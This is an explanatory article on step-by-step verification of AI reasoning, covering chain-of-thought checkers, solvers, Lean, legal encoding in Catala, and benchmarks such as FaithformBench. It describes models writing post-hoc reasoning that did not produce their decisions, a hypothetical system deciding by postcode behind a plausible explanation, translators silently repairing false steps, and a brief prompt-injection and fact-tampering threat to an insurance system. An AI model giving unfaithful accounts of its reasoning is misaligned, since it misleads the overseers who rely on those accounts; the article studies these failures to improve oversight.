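# Step-by-step verified reasoning as explanation and assurance for AI decisions

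## What it means to verify an AI's reasoning step by step

An AI decision system built for step-by-step verification writes out its reasons as a series of short statements, and a separate checker tests each one before anyone acts on the result. The checker may be a logic program, a proof-checking program or another AI model. Most current work applies the method to large language models, programs trained to predict text, which can produce fluent reasoning with a mistake in the middle. People who build such systems hope to get a true account of why the system decided as it did and good grounds for believing that the decision is right.

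Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, explain their checking method with a small benefits case. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A rule gives benefits to a child under 21 who lives with a parent. Does Charlie qualify in 2023? A language model might write four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent.
2. In 2023 Charlie is 18 at most.
3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
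4. So Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

Researchers call text like this, written before the answer, a chain of thought. This case is useful because the answer is plainly yes, so any difficulty comes from the checking and not from the problem.

### Steps, premises and what follows from them

A step is one of these statements together with the earlier statements it should follow from. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) represents a step as a pair consisting of a selection of statements and the inference from them. In this form, step 4 includes the three lines above it.

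A premise is a statement taken as given in the reasoning. Charlie's birth year is a premise from the case file, and the under-21 rule is one from the rule book. Step 2 also needs a premise that nobody wrote down: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A human reader supplies this without noticing, but a logic program can't connect 2005 with 18 until someone adds the premise.

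Premises entail a statement if it must be true whenever they are all true, and a step is valid if its premises and the earlier steps entail it. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. Step 3 is valid because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21, so the rule covers them. If step 2 had instead read "Charlie is at most 15", Feng and colleagues would classify the error as a contradiction. That seems slightly wrong, because the premise about ages, as they word it, sets only an upper limit, and a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The step would be unsupported but still consistent with the premises and earlier steps. It would be a contradiction if there were also a lower limit, such as that Charlie turns 18 during 2023 and so is at least 17.

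A step is grounded if its premises appear in the case documents or belong to accepted common knowledge. If the case documents had no rule about children who live with a parent, step 3 would be ungrounded, however reasonable it sounded. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) use "grounding error" for a step that draws on information missing from the premises it cites.

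Finally, an explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached reasons are the program's real ones. They also argue that readers can't test faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Papers on turning language into logic often call a formula "faithful" if it matches its sentence, but "translation fidelity" is a less confusing name for that property.

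### Four questions about one decision

These definitions lead to four questions, and a system can fail any one of them while passing the other three.

| Question | How Charlie's case can fail on this alone |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Step 2 reads "at most 15", and the system really did reason that way. |
| Are the premises true? | The file has the wrong birth year: Charlie was born in 2001 and is too old. |
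| Does the formula mean the same as the sentence? | The formula for the rule omits the condition about living with a parent. |
| Did these steps produce the decision? | The system approved Charlie because of his postcode and wrote the steps afterwards. |

The wrong birth year shows that a step can be grounded in the file without being true. Step 1 agrees with the file, so a checker that compares the two will pass it, and checking the logic won't find the error either. The omitted condition doesn't affect Charlie, because he does live with Bob, so a test on his case alone would not expose it. The omission causes a problem with the next applicant, a 19-year-old who lives alone.

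A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it are correct. Ling and colleagues show a GPT-3.5 solution to a dice problem about how much more likely a roll above 3 is than two even rolls in a row. The true probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so the difference is 1/4. The model calculated 1/3 and 1/12, which are both wrong but also differ by 1/4, so its final answer was correct.

Researchers have been fairly open that the translation can be wrong. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to reason with a logic solver, measures the quality of the formulas separately because a successful solver run does not show that the formulas mean what they should. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, combines independent translations by two models with audits and expert review, and still lists shared misreadings among the errors that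 may remain. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes experiments in which the steps often had not produced the decision, because the models built their reasoning after reaching the conclusion.

### Translate, check, report

Most of these systems work in three stages. First, a language model translates each sentence into a formula, which is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it. A checker then tests each step in order against everything it has accepted so far. Finally, the system reports the result to a person or sends it back to the model for another try.

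In Feng and colleagues' version, step 1 of Charlie's case fails at first because the store of accepted statements is empty, so a language model searches for support and finds it in the question. Step 2 also fails until the model proposes the premise about ages and birth years. The rule in the source document supports step 3, and step 4 needs no new premise. The search can produce nonsense (Feng and colleagues give the hypothetical example "the sky is purple"), so they can also use a language model to judge whether each added premise is acceptable.

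The system labels each failed step as contradicting earlier steps, lacking grounding, or impossible to translate. When a chain passes, the system lists its premises. This list may be the most useful part of the output for a caseworker, because it shows exactly what they are assuming if they accept the conclusion. Feng and colleagues note that their method can prove that the formulas follow from the premises it found, but cannot guarantee that the original sentences or the premises are correct.

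Designs differ in when they check the reasoning. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model writes its full chain along with a structured record of it, and the checks run afterwards. During training, the model gets the high reward only if every step passes, so one bad step lowers the reward as much as ten would. Ganguly and colleagues instead let the model use the solver before it answers. The model writes a set of formulas, runs the solver, fixes any errors and then answers. Across 37 benchmarks, training raised their smallest model's per-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0% and reduced its average number of solver calls from 4.10 to 2.52.

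*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives the checker a larger role. The language model only translates the problem for a solver, which works out the answer, and a last component puts that answer into ordinary language. Strictly speaking, this leaves no chain of thought to check, because the solver does the reasoning.

### What each kind of checker guarantees

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test step 2, it takes the premises, adds the denial of the step (Charlie is over 18) and looks for a way to make them all true. If there is none, the step follows from the premises. Several of the systems above use Z3, a Microsoft solver that also handles arithmetic. The guarantee covers every possible situation, which testing on examples cannot do. However, it applies only to the formulas, and it holds only if the solver has no relevant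 bug. Some solvers therefore produce a certificate, a record of their reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

A proof assistant such as Lean needs a person or a model to supply the proof, and accepts it only if every inference passes a small trusted core called the kernel. The guarantee resembles a solver's, with much less code to trust. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes the aim as concentrating trust in a part small enough to inspect, and notes that even a perfect kernel can't protect against contradictory axioms. If someone entered a benefits code with contradictory rules, Lean could accept one proof that Charlie qualifies and another that he does not. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, adds that proofs mean nothing if the definitions or the theorem statements are wrong. Paulson, who built the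 proof assistant Isabelle, worries about this more for real-world problems than for mathematics, where most of the definitions already exist.

A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether a step is correct. Because it reads plain sentences, it can check reasoning that nobody knows how to put into logic, and there is no need to ask whether a formula matches the original sentence. But it can't guarantee that its judgments are right, so its reliability has to be measured, and early results were poor. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 whole chains of reasoning, 50 sound and 50 flawed from each of several datasets. On grade-school mathematics it correctly identified 98% of the sound chains but only 4% of the flawed ones, because it approved nearly everything. To address this, they showed the model one step at a time, with only the premises that step cites.

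Newer verifiers are trained specifically to avoid that habit. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a model that labels every step of a mathematical proof. The step-level part of its training reward is the share of correct steps it accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it catches, so approving every step earns zero for that part when a proof contains both kinds. The benchmark behind it counts a proof as correct if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the sentences match the formal proof. The test data therefore still depends on whether the translation between the sentences and the formal proof is accurate.

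*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies verifiers as symbolic (such as proof checkers), learned, or a hybrid of the two. Feng and colleagues' full method is a hybrid in which Z3 tests the logic and a language model judges the premises, so a "passed" result for a chain rests on two different kinds of evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

Programs that give their reasons in steps are about fifty years old. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by applying if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule in use as program code. The group realised that an English version would help physicians too, and Randall Davis expanded this into two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*,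 by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives examples of both. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer and the conditions already established. HOW showed the source of one of those conditions, sometimes another rule and sometimes only the physician's own earlier answer ("You said so"). The replies came from a stored record of the rules the program had tried and whether each had succeeded, so they described the actual computation. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked first among the requirements for such a program.

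Logicians came to checkable steps out of a concern for correctness. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, quote John McCarthy proposing in 1961 that computers check proofs, including proofs that engineering systems meet their specifications. They date Automath, Nicolaas de Bruijn's language for writing machine-checkable proofs, to 1967–68. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson (2025) dates to 1975 in *50 years of proof assistants*, introduced a kernel that alone could create theorems, so users could trust a result even after the system had discarded its long proof. Work on language models followed in 2022 and 2023. Creswell and Shanahan split each step between two models, one to select statements and one to draw the inference. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the inference to a solver, and Pan and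 colleagues did the same a few months later. Ling and colleagues instead kept everything in ordinary language. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces models that score single steps of mathematical solutions to the same period, particularly to work by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues.

### Explanation and assurance are separate claims

Someone who calls a decision "verified" may be claiming that the written steps are why the system made it, or that the decision is right. The explanation claim depends on whether the steps produced the decision, while the assurance claim depends on the other three questions: whether the steps follow, whether the premises are true and whether the formulas match their sentences. If the answer to all three is yes, Charlie qualifies, however the model reached its decision.

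MYCIN explained its conclusions well, but the evidence that it solved problems well came from separate formal evaluations. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes an attempt to teach medical students with the program's rules. Under one rule, if a patient had bacterial meningitis and was receiving steroids, and the evidence about the cause was only circumstantial, MYCIN concluded that the organism might be E. coli or one of two other bacteria. MYCIN could print this rule on demand, but the program had no record of why steroids should point to those bacteria, so a student who asked for the reason could get only more rules. MYCIN's explanations of its own behavior also had gaps. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the real reason it asked one question before another was often just a rule number.

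In the postcode version of Charlie's case, the four steps had no part in the decision, but checking them still shows that he qualifies. That may be enough for Charlie, but it is not enough for an auditor who wants to know how the system will treat other people, because this kind of assurance covers only the decisions that someone has checked. The system may refuse another applicant because of their postcode, and the auditor could not foresee that from Charlie's verified file.

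Some designs try to secure both claims by deriving the answer from the written steps. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a solver computes the answer from the symbolic chain, which they say guarantees a faithful explanation. Pan and colleagues say much the same of their system, provided the problem is formulated correctly. That condition concerns assurance. If a rule is mistranslated, the solver still gets its answer from that rule, so the formulas explain the answer accurately even though it may be wrong.

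The explanation is weakest at an earlier step, when the model chooses its formulas. A model biased toward approving Charlie could write a rule that lets him through, and the solver's record would not show the bias. Creswell and Shanahan block a similar shortcut by hiding the question from the model that draws each inference, so that it cannot jump straight to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim like any other. They mention attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that weight some input words above others. Some researchers took those weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them.

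## Writing the rules of the decision in logic

A solver applies the rules it is given, so it can't detect a missing condition like the one in Charlie's case. Teams therefore write the rules as a separate step, once for each rule book, and have people review them before the system makes any decisions. A mistake in a rule affects every later decision that uses it, and each wrong approval will come with a valid proof.

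### From a rule book to formulas

The team first has to pick a decision narrow enough to have a definite answer, such as "Does this person qualify for the benefit on this date?" rather than "What should the office do for this family?"

The next step is to list the variables, meaning every fact that can affect the outcome. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for statutes in which the programmer declares the variables before writing any rule. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The statute leaves much implicit, including the periods of residence that must be recorded and the types of tax return. The programmer also has to decide how many days count as "two years", because Catala counts durations in days.

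The third job is to write each rule as a formula. Charlie's rule, for any person x, might be:

age(x) < 21 and lives_with_parent(x) → qualifies(x)

The formula's arrow runs only from the conditions to the conclusion, so a solver can use it to prove that Charlie qualifies but never that someone else does not. To refuse anyone, the team must either add the reverse rule (only people who meet these conditions qualify) or adopt the convention that the office refuses whoever it cannot show to qualify. The convention is convenient, but a forgotten rule or a missing fact then leads to a refusal.

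Finally, the team runs the formulas on cases that officials have already decided. The most useful cases are those near a boundary, such as applicants aged 20 and 21, and those that fail exactly one condition.

### Experts who write law as code

Catala comes from a line of work in which lawyers and programmers write the formulas themselves. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) points out that the machine can't do any legal reasoning, so the programmer has to make the code match both the letter and the intent of the law. This went badly in French agencies because of how the work was organised. Staff at one large administration told Merigoux and colleagues that lawyers wrote a long description of the statute, programmers coded from the description, often without opening the statute, and the two groups then spent hours on the phone. With Catala, a lawyer and a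 programmer sit together and put the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. The work is slow, with four two-hour sessions covering about 15% of section 121.

The method found errors. Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, which 27 articles of the Social Security Code govern, and compared their results with the state's official simulator. The test cases showed no differences. But the simulator had no option for children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which belongs to a public project called OpenFisca. The code applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories, where the law has no such cap. OpenFisca's developers fixed this error, which the test cases had missed.

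A later project studied French housing benefits. The researchers could not see the source code of Cristal, the program that calculates the benefits, so they rebuilt the calculation from the law and met the officials who draft it. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* classifies programmers' small, unnoticed choices as imprecision, simplification or "invisibilization". It also reports that errors in the published legal texts are quite normal, and that nobody in the administration had an overview of this area of law. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, notes that few earlier projects had tried to replicate a program already in use. Another exception is Mlang, which *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents as a replacement for the tax authority's old software. Its developers reverse-engineered the existing system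 and tested the new one against the authority's private test suite. These tests are good evidence that the two programs agree, but weaker evidence that either follows the law.

Human review also has limits. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one comparison sign in a Catala version of part of section 121 and showed the code to 18 law students with no programming experience. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students were French and new to US tax law. Still, five students were ready to certify incorrect code, so a reviewer's certification should not count for much on its own.

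Software can supply the cases to review. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program on one invented household and records the conditions that determined the result. A solver then reverses one condition and searches for a household that fits the new set. The tool repeats this until it has explored every route through the program or runs out of time. For French housing benefits, it produced 186,390 test households in under seven hours of computing time. It detects crashes and clashing rules by itself, but only a lawyer can tell whether an amount is legally right. To make the sums easier to do by hand, the tool uses round numbers where it can, such as an income of $11,000 instead of $10,000.01. Checking all 186,390 households by hand is still impractical, so a team has to choose a sample.

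### Rules that a model drafts and people correct

A language model can instead write the first draft of the rules. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) applies this to insurance claims. A large model reads the 20-to-50-page contract once and writes down the kinds of object involved (people, cars), the properties and relations that matter ("is sick", "is a relative of"), and the rules that connect them to cover. Each property has a written definition, because contracts redefine ordinary words and may exclude cousins from "relatives". Experts can then correct the result. When a claim arrives, a smaller model picks out the people and facts in it, and Z3 tries to prove from these and the rules that the claim is covered. If it can't, the claim fails.

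Peer and Stabinger compared each sentence of a travel policy with its formula, without looking at the test claims, and found missing clauses, missing properties and vague definitions. Fixing these raised accuracy on 130 claims from 72.94% to 87.17%, which still left about one claim in eight wrong. Each kind of fix added nearly five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, scored 76.50% when it read the contract and decided directly, so it did better than the uncorrected rules. The data are private. The researchers also made the corrections themselves, so an insurer's own staff might gain less.

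Separating the rules from the claims also lets a company ask for human review whenever a proof uses a sensitive property such as "seriously injured". A claimant can't add a rule by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in the submitted text, but Peer and Stabinger go too far in describing the system as immune to it. They concede that an attacker might alter the facts that reach the solver, and a false fact may be enough to get a claim paid. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also begin with rules that a model drafts from a document and a person reviews.

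### Exceptions, clashes and loose wording

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 caps the exempt profit at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and then denies the exemption to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. Exceptions like these are hard to express in ordinary logic, where adding a statement can never remove a conclusion. If one formula sets everyone's tax rate at 20%, a second formula that sets the rate for poor households at 10% contradicts it.

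Catala uses default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate it with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20%, households earning $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. A family with four children and an income of $9,000 meets both exceptions, so Catala stops and reports a conflict. It would do this even if both exceptions gave the same rate. This seems right, since someone with legal authority ought to decide which exception takes precedence. The two exceptions would look consistent as ordinary formulas until a case like this family's came up.

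Legal wording can be hard to translate into logic even when it contains no exceptions. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model generators translate sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, into formulas about the order of events. All the formulas for a section had the same meaning in only 25% of sections, compared with 86.7% on an established benchmark with sentences of about nine words. A vendor's accuracy on short test sentences is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a statute. Saha and colleagues then had the models revise their formulas wherever the formulas disagreed. Of 106 laws reviewed, 89 ended with a formula that met a condition every correct formula must meet, but that a wrong formula can also meet.

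No formula can settle the meaning of some terms. Suppose a benefit requires "reasonable efforts" to find work. The team can replace the phrase with a threshold, perhaps ten applications a month, but that creates a new rule that no legislature approved. Or it can make "reasonable" a variable for a caseworker to fill in. The solver then combines the caseworker's judgment correctly with the rest of the rule, but does not check the judgment itself.

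### Two audits of a dialysis specification

A solver can find signs of some of these faults. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system that audits written requirements for medical devices. Hall and Eiers tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. A language model translated all 64 into formulas using one fixed list of 85 variables, so that the formulas would be compatible.

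The first audit puts four questions to Z3:

- Can all the requirements hold at once?
- Can the condition that triggers each requirement ever occur?
- Is it possible to break each requirement?
- Do the other requirements already imply this one?

The dialysis requirements passed the first three checks. The fourth flagged two of the 64 as redundant. One of these says the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement says the pressure must always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so under the formulas the alarm can never be triggered. On a real machine the pressure may still drop, and the patient would then need the alarm. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason to review a requirement rather than as a final judgment on it.

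The second audit looks for ambiguity. The model translates each requirement five times, and Z3 checks whether the translations mean the same thing. If two differ, Z3 produces an example of a situation that one allows and the other forbids. The audit flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of these set different air-detection limits, one for flows of "0 to 200" mL per minute and the other for "200 to 400", and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200. The model then used the examples to rewrite all 12 requirements until its translations of each agreed.

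However, agreement does not guarantee correctness. One original requirement has a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version has "exactly the set rate", which omits dosing by volume. VERIMED shows the new wording to a user, who would have to notice the omission.

A consistent set of rules can also be badly wrong. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of every requirement. One reversed the instruction to disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. All 64 altered sets remained consistent. VERIMED caught 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered formula with the original. A team writing its first set of rules has no original.

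In a further test, a model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state, and Z3 checked the answers against the formulas. With no feedback, 55.4% passed. Telling the model which requirements it had violated raised this to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5%. An answer passes if it follows from the formulas, so if a formula is wrong, the feedback will steer the model toward the same mistake.

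### Formulas to enforce and formulas to rely on

The pressure requirement caused trouble because the solver relied on something that the machine was supposed to enforce. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) builds a method on the difference between enforcing a formula and relying on it. A formula that a system enforces must be sufficient for the intent, so whatever passes it must satisfy what the rule's author meant. A formula that someone relies on must be necessary, so it must hold whenever the intent is met. Neither has to match the intent exactly. In Charlie's case, "under 21" alone is necessary but not sufficient, and "under 21, living with a parent and in full-time education" is sufficient but not necessary.

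Their method has four stages:

1. A language model writes about ten candidate formulas for one sentence.
2. A solver merges candidates with the same meaning and orders the rest by strength. One candidate is stronger than another if it entails the other and the reverse fails. Acar and Goldweber call the result an entailment graph.
3. A downward search starts from the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones for as long as they remain sufficient.
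4. An upward search starts from the weakest candidates and moves to stronger ones for as long as they remain necessary.

No solver can compare a formula with an English sentence, so a language model decides each move. The graph lets the model judge only the difference between two neighbouring candidates. Suppose u has already been accepted as sufficient and v is weaker. The situations that u allows are already settled, so v is sufficient exactly when the situations in "v and not u" also satisfy the sentence. For a move up from v to the stronger u, the model judges whether the sentence guarantees "if v then u", which is what u adds to v.

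Their main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The strongest candidates require mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates, plus either a signed payment token or an address on an approved list. A weaker one requires mutual TLS alone, and a weaker one still accepts any valid credential. The right choice depends on the context:

| Context | Weakest sufficient | Strongest necessary | Still open |
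|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network, under the card industry's security standard | Mutual TLS and token | Mutual TLS and token | Nothing |
| At least two independent layers of authentication required | Mutual TLS and token, or mutual TLS and approved address | Mutual TLS | Would some other second layer do? |
| Trusted internal network | Any credential, as a standing rule | Any credential, on requests that arrive | Does the rule bind before there is any traffic? |

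In the card-payment context, the downward search first drops the approved list, because no list can cover all the legitimate traffic on an open network. It then tries to drop the token but stops, because the card standard requires proof of authorisation for payments. The upward search reaches the same candidate, so the context determines the meaning.

The second row is less convincing because Acar and Goldweber have the model accept mutual TLS as necessary, although a token plus an approved address would also make two layers. They count both as layers elsewhere in the example. A customer might rely on mutual TLS even though the rule does not guarantee it.

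This kind of error matters because the guarantee depends on one assumption, that the model never accepts a false entailment. Acar and Goldweber prove that if this holds, every formula from the downward search is safe to enforce and every formula from the upward search is safe to rely on, however poor the candidates were. They checked the proofs in Lean. Wrongly accepting a move can let violations through. If the model wrongly refuses a move, the search only stops early, with a formula that is stricter than necessary in the downward search or less informative than it could be in the upward search.

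They tested the method on 64 security properties for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of these, all the candidates meant the same thing. For the other 20, an expert judged each selection against how real deployments behaved. They compared the method with three others. The first takes the largest group of equivalent candidates. The second, universal self-consistency, asks a model to pick the candidate most consistent with the rest. The third uses the same model without the graph and asks about each candidate separately.

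| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The two voting methods were unsafe in 25% and 10% of cases, and the graph in none. One property requires every method in a web interface to have logging switched on. An interface with no methods satisfied four of the ten candidates, while three required at least one method. Majority voting chose the first group, although on Amazon's cloud an interface without logging counts as a violation.

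A larger test, on 152 further statements, many of them altered versions of the originals, went less well. A model flagged 13 of the graph's selections for inspection by hand. Three were unsafe because the model had accepted a false entailment. Two of these allowed the setting "enabled" in lower case, which the cloud service does not recognise, so encryption would stay off. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, but the software selected one anyway because it never checks its starting points. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions and report that the method is safe on "at least" 149 of 152. But nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so 149 is a maximum, and it falls to 139 if those ten are judged by the formulas the software actually produced.

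The assumption was also tested directly on the 20 expert-judged cases, in which the model accepted 30 entailments. A solver confirmed 22 of them, refuted one and could not decide seven. The sample is small, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the entailments and did the flagging, so it could have made the same misreading at each step.

A strict rule can also achieve this kind of safety easily. Joining all the candidates with "and" passed one of the safety checks on all 152 statements, so the 18 exact matches are more impressive than the absence of unsafe selections. An over-strict rule is mostly a nuisance in cloud security, but in benefits it would deny money to people who are entitled to it. A benefits office could use both searches to approve applicants who meet the sufficient formula, refuse those who fail the necessary one, and send the rest to a caseworker.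 Acar and Goldweber prove that every situation falls into exactly one of these three groups if the model's judgments are sound, though they have not tried the idea on benefits.

### Decisions to keep out of rules

Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to law that leaves little to human judgment, such as taxes, family benefits, pensions, fines and billing contracts. That is a sensible first test, but a single statute can require both calculation and judgment. Charlie's age can be calculated, but deciding whether he "lives with" a parent he sees at weekends may take judgment.

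Writing the rules in logic adds little when one judgment decides nearly every case. If most refusals depend on whether an applicant made reasonable efforts, the proof will be valid but explain almost nothing, and calling the result "verified" will mislead people about where the decision came from.

Another is disagreement that persists after rewriting. Someone can settle what happens at exactly 200 mL per minute by choosing an answer, and no patient is worse off for having a clear rule. But if lawyers still read a clause differently after several attempts to clarify it, the text has probably left the decision open on purpose. Disagreement about test cases matters too, because if experienced officials can't agree on the right outcome for a dozen old files, the team has nothing to test its formulas against.

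It also helps to ask how the office handles cases now. The French housing study found a "frontier of automation" between the cases the administration's program handles and those its staff handle. A team that encodes only the published law could easily automate cases that staff now decide by hand, without learning why those cases are left to staff.

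## Translating cases and reasoning steps into formulas

Even after the rules have been translated into logic, the facts of each new case, the applicant's question and every step the model writes still need translating. A language model translates them, usually without human review. The solver checks only the resulting formulas, so if a step reads "Charlie is 28 at most, so he is under 21" and the translator writes 18 instead of 28, the solver will accept the formula and the system will report the original sentence as verified.

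Small error rates add up over many cases. Suppose a translator gets 2% of steps wrong and each case has four steps. If the errors are independent, nearly 800 of every 10,000 cases contain at least one mistranslation.

Software can easily check whether a formula is well formed, but well-formed formulas often fail to match the original text. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested this for mathematical statements translated into Lean. One AI agent's statements compiled 87.2% of the time, but only 57.7% both compiled and were judged by two language models to match the original. So about a third of the statements that compiled failed the comparison. The language models can also be wrong, and checking against published translations is not much more reliable. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 reference translations in the mathematics benchmark ProofNet, found that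 104 were mathematically false and another 100 did not match their text.

The choice of formal language also affects how many problems a model solves. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven models translate the same puzzles into four formal languages. On average, the models solved 65.3% of the puzzles with first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") and 45.8% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules. Most of the models were small and the ranking of the languages varied between models, so a team should test its own combination of model and language.

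### Three ways to get a step wrong

FaithformBench, a benchmark from August 2026, tests how well translators handle single steps of mathematical reasoning. Its developers distinguish three failures, which arithmetic from Charlie's case can illustrate:

- **Error induction:** a valid step becomes an invalid formula. "18 is less than 21" becomes 18 > 21.
- **Silent correction:** an invalid step becomes a valid formula. "2023 − 2005 = 28" becomes 2023 − 2005 = 18.
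- **Semantic drift:** the formula means something different, even if its validity stays the same. "2023 − 2005 = 18" becomes 18 = 18.

Error induction often happens when a translator leaves out something a reader would take for granted. In one FaithformBench example, a step about the roots of a particular equation became a false claim about any three numbers whose product is 1. *Know Your Limits* describes a similar problem with real contracts, where the translators failed to supply the unstated assumptions that a conclusion needed, even when explicitly prompted. Such errors are annoying but fairly safe, because the correct step fails the check and someone reviews it.

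Silent correction is worse because it hides the invalid steps that the checker is meant to catch. Given "2 × 54 = 118", a translator called StepFun wrote a formula with the correct answer, 108. In another problem, x was a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and an invalid step gave 3ˣ⁺² as 51 instead of 45. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and the false step could be proved because anything follows from a contradiction.

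### What FaithformBench found

The developers took 1,179 correct solutions to problems from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. They split the solutions into steps and kept the 12,784 that made a checkable claim, each with the earlier steps it depended on. GPT-5.2 then wrote a broken version of every step by changing as little as possible, often just a sign or a bound. Three language models judged, on average, 97.8% of the broken versions to be wrong. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

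Eight translators turned both versions of each step into Lean. Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald are small models trained specifically for this task. The other four were the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, then tried twice to prove each formula and twice to prove its negation. A good translator should produce provable formulas from the original steps and refutable ones from the broken steps.

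Among the specialised translators, Goedel did best overall, but it also repaired the most broken steps. The same four appear in *MathForm* (2026), which scores translators on six other mathematics benchmarks. Those scores put them in the same order:

| Translator | Result on FaithformBench | Compiles, *MathForm* average | Compiles and matches the original, *MathForm* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | Best of the four overall, with the fewest good steps refuted and the most broken steps repaired | 78.2% | 60.1% |
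| StepFun | Second | 58.1% | 39.6% |
| Kimina | Well behind StepFun | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| Herald | Last, with the most unusable outputs | 64.1% | 27.6% |

Of the four, only Goedel kept its rate of unusable outputs below 10% on the three harder problem sets. A team choosing by the *MathForm* scores would pick Goedel and would not learn about the repairs, because such benchmarks normally contain only correct statements.

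The developers think this happens because specialised translators learn from correct Lean statements and proofs. In that training, a formula that can't be proved is usually a bad translation, so the translators learn to turn false sums into true ones. The developers did not retrain a translator to test this, but a second experiment is consistent with it. They used a simple program to put cruder mistakes into the steps, mostly by changing numbers and operators. On the three harder sets, the share of broken steps that Goedel turned into provable formulas rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points, so it apparently fixed obvious mistakes more readily than subtle ones.

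All four general models repaired fewer broken steps than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat Goedel overall on every set of problems. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of special training, because the general models are far larger and their prompt told them not to correct mathematical errors and gave examples of false statements translated as written. Some of their advantage may come from that instruction. It is easy to add to other translators, but it won't remove the problem. Given a false equation in which a customer's change was the amount paid *plus* the cost, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the equation in as an assumption and then "proved" it from itself.

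### Working out the score

FaithformBench combines three rates into one number. The false-negative rate is the share of good steps whose formulas the prover refutes. The false-positive rate is the share of broken steps whose formulas it proves. The failure rate is the share of all steps for which the translator produces nothing usable. The score is

½ × false-negative rate + ½ × false-positive rate + failure rate.

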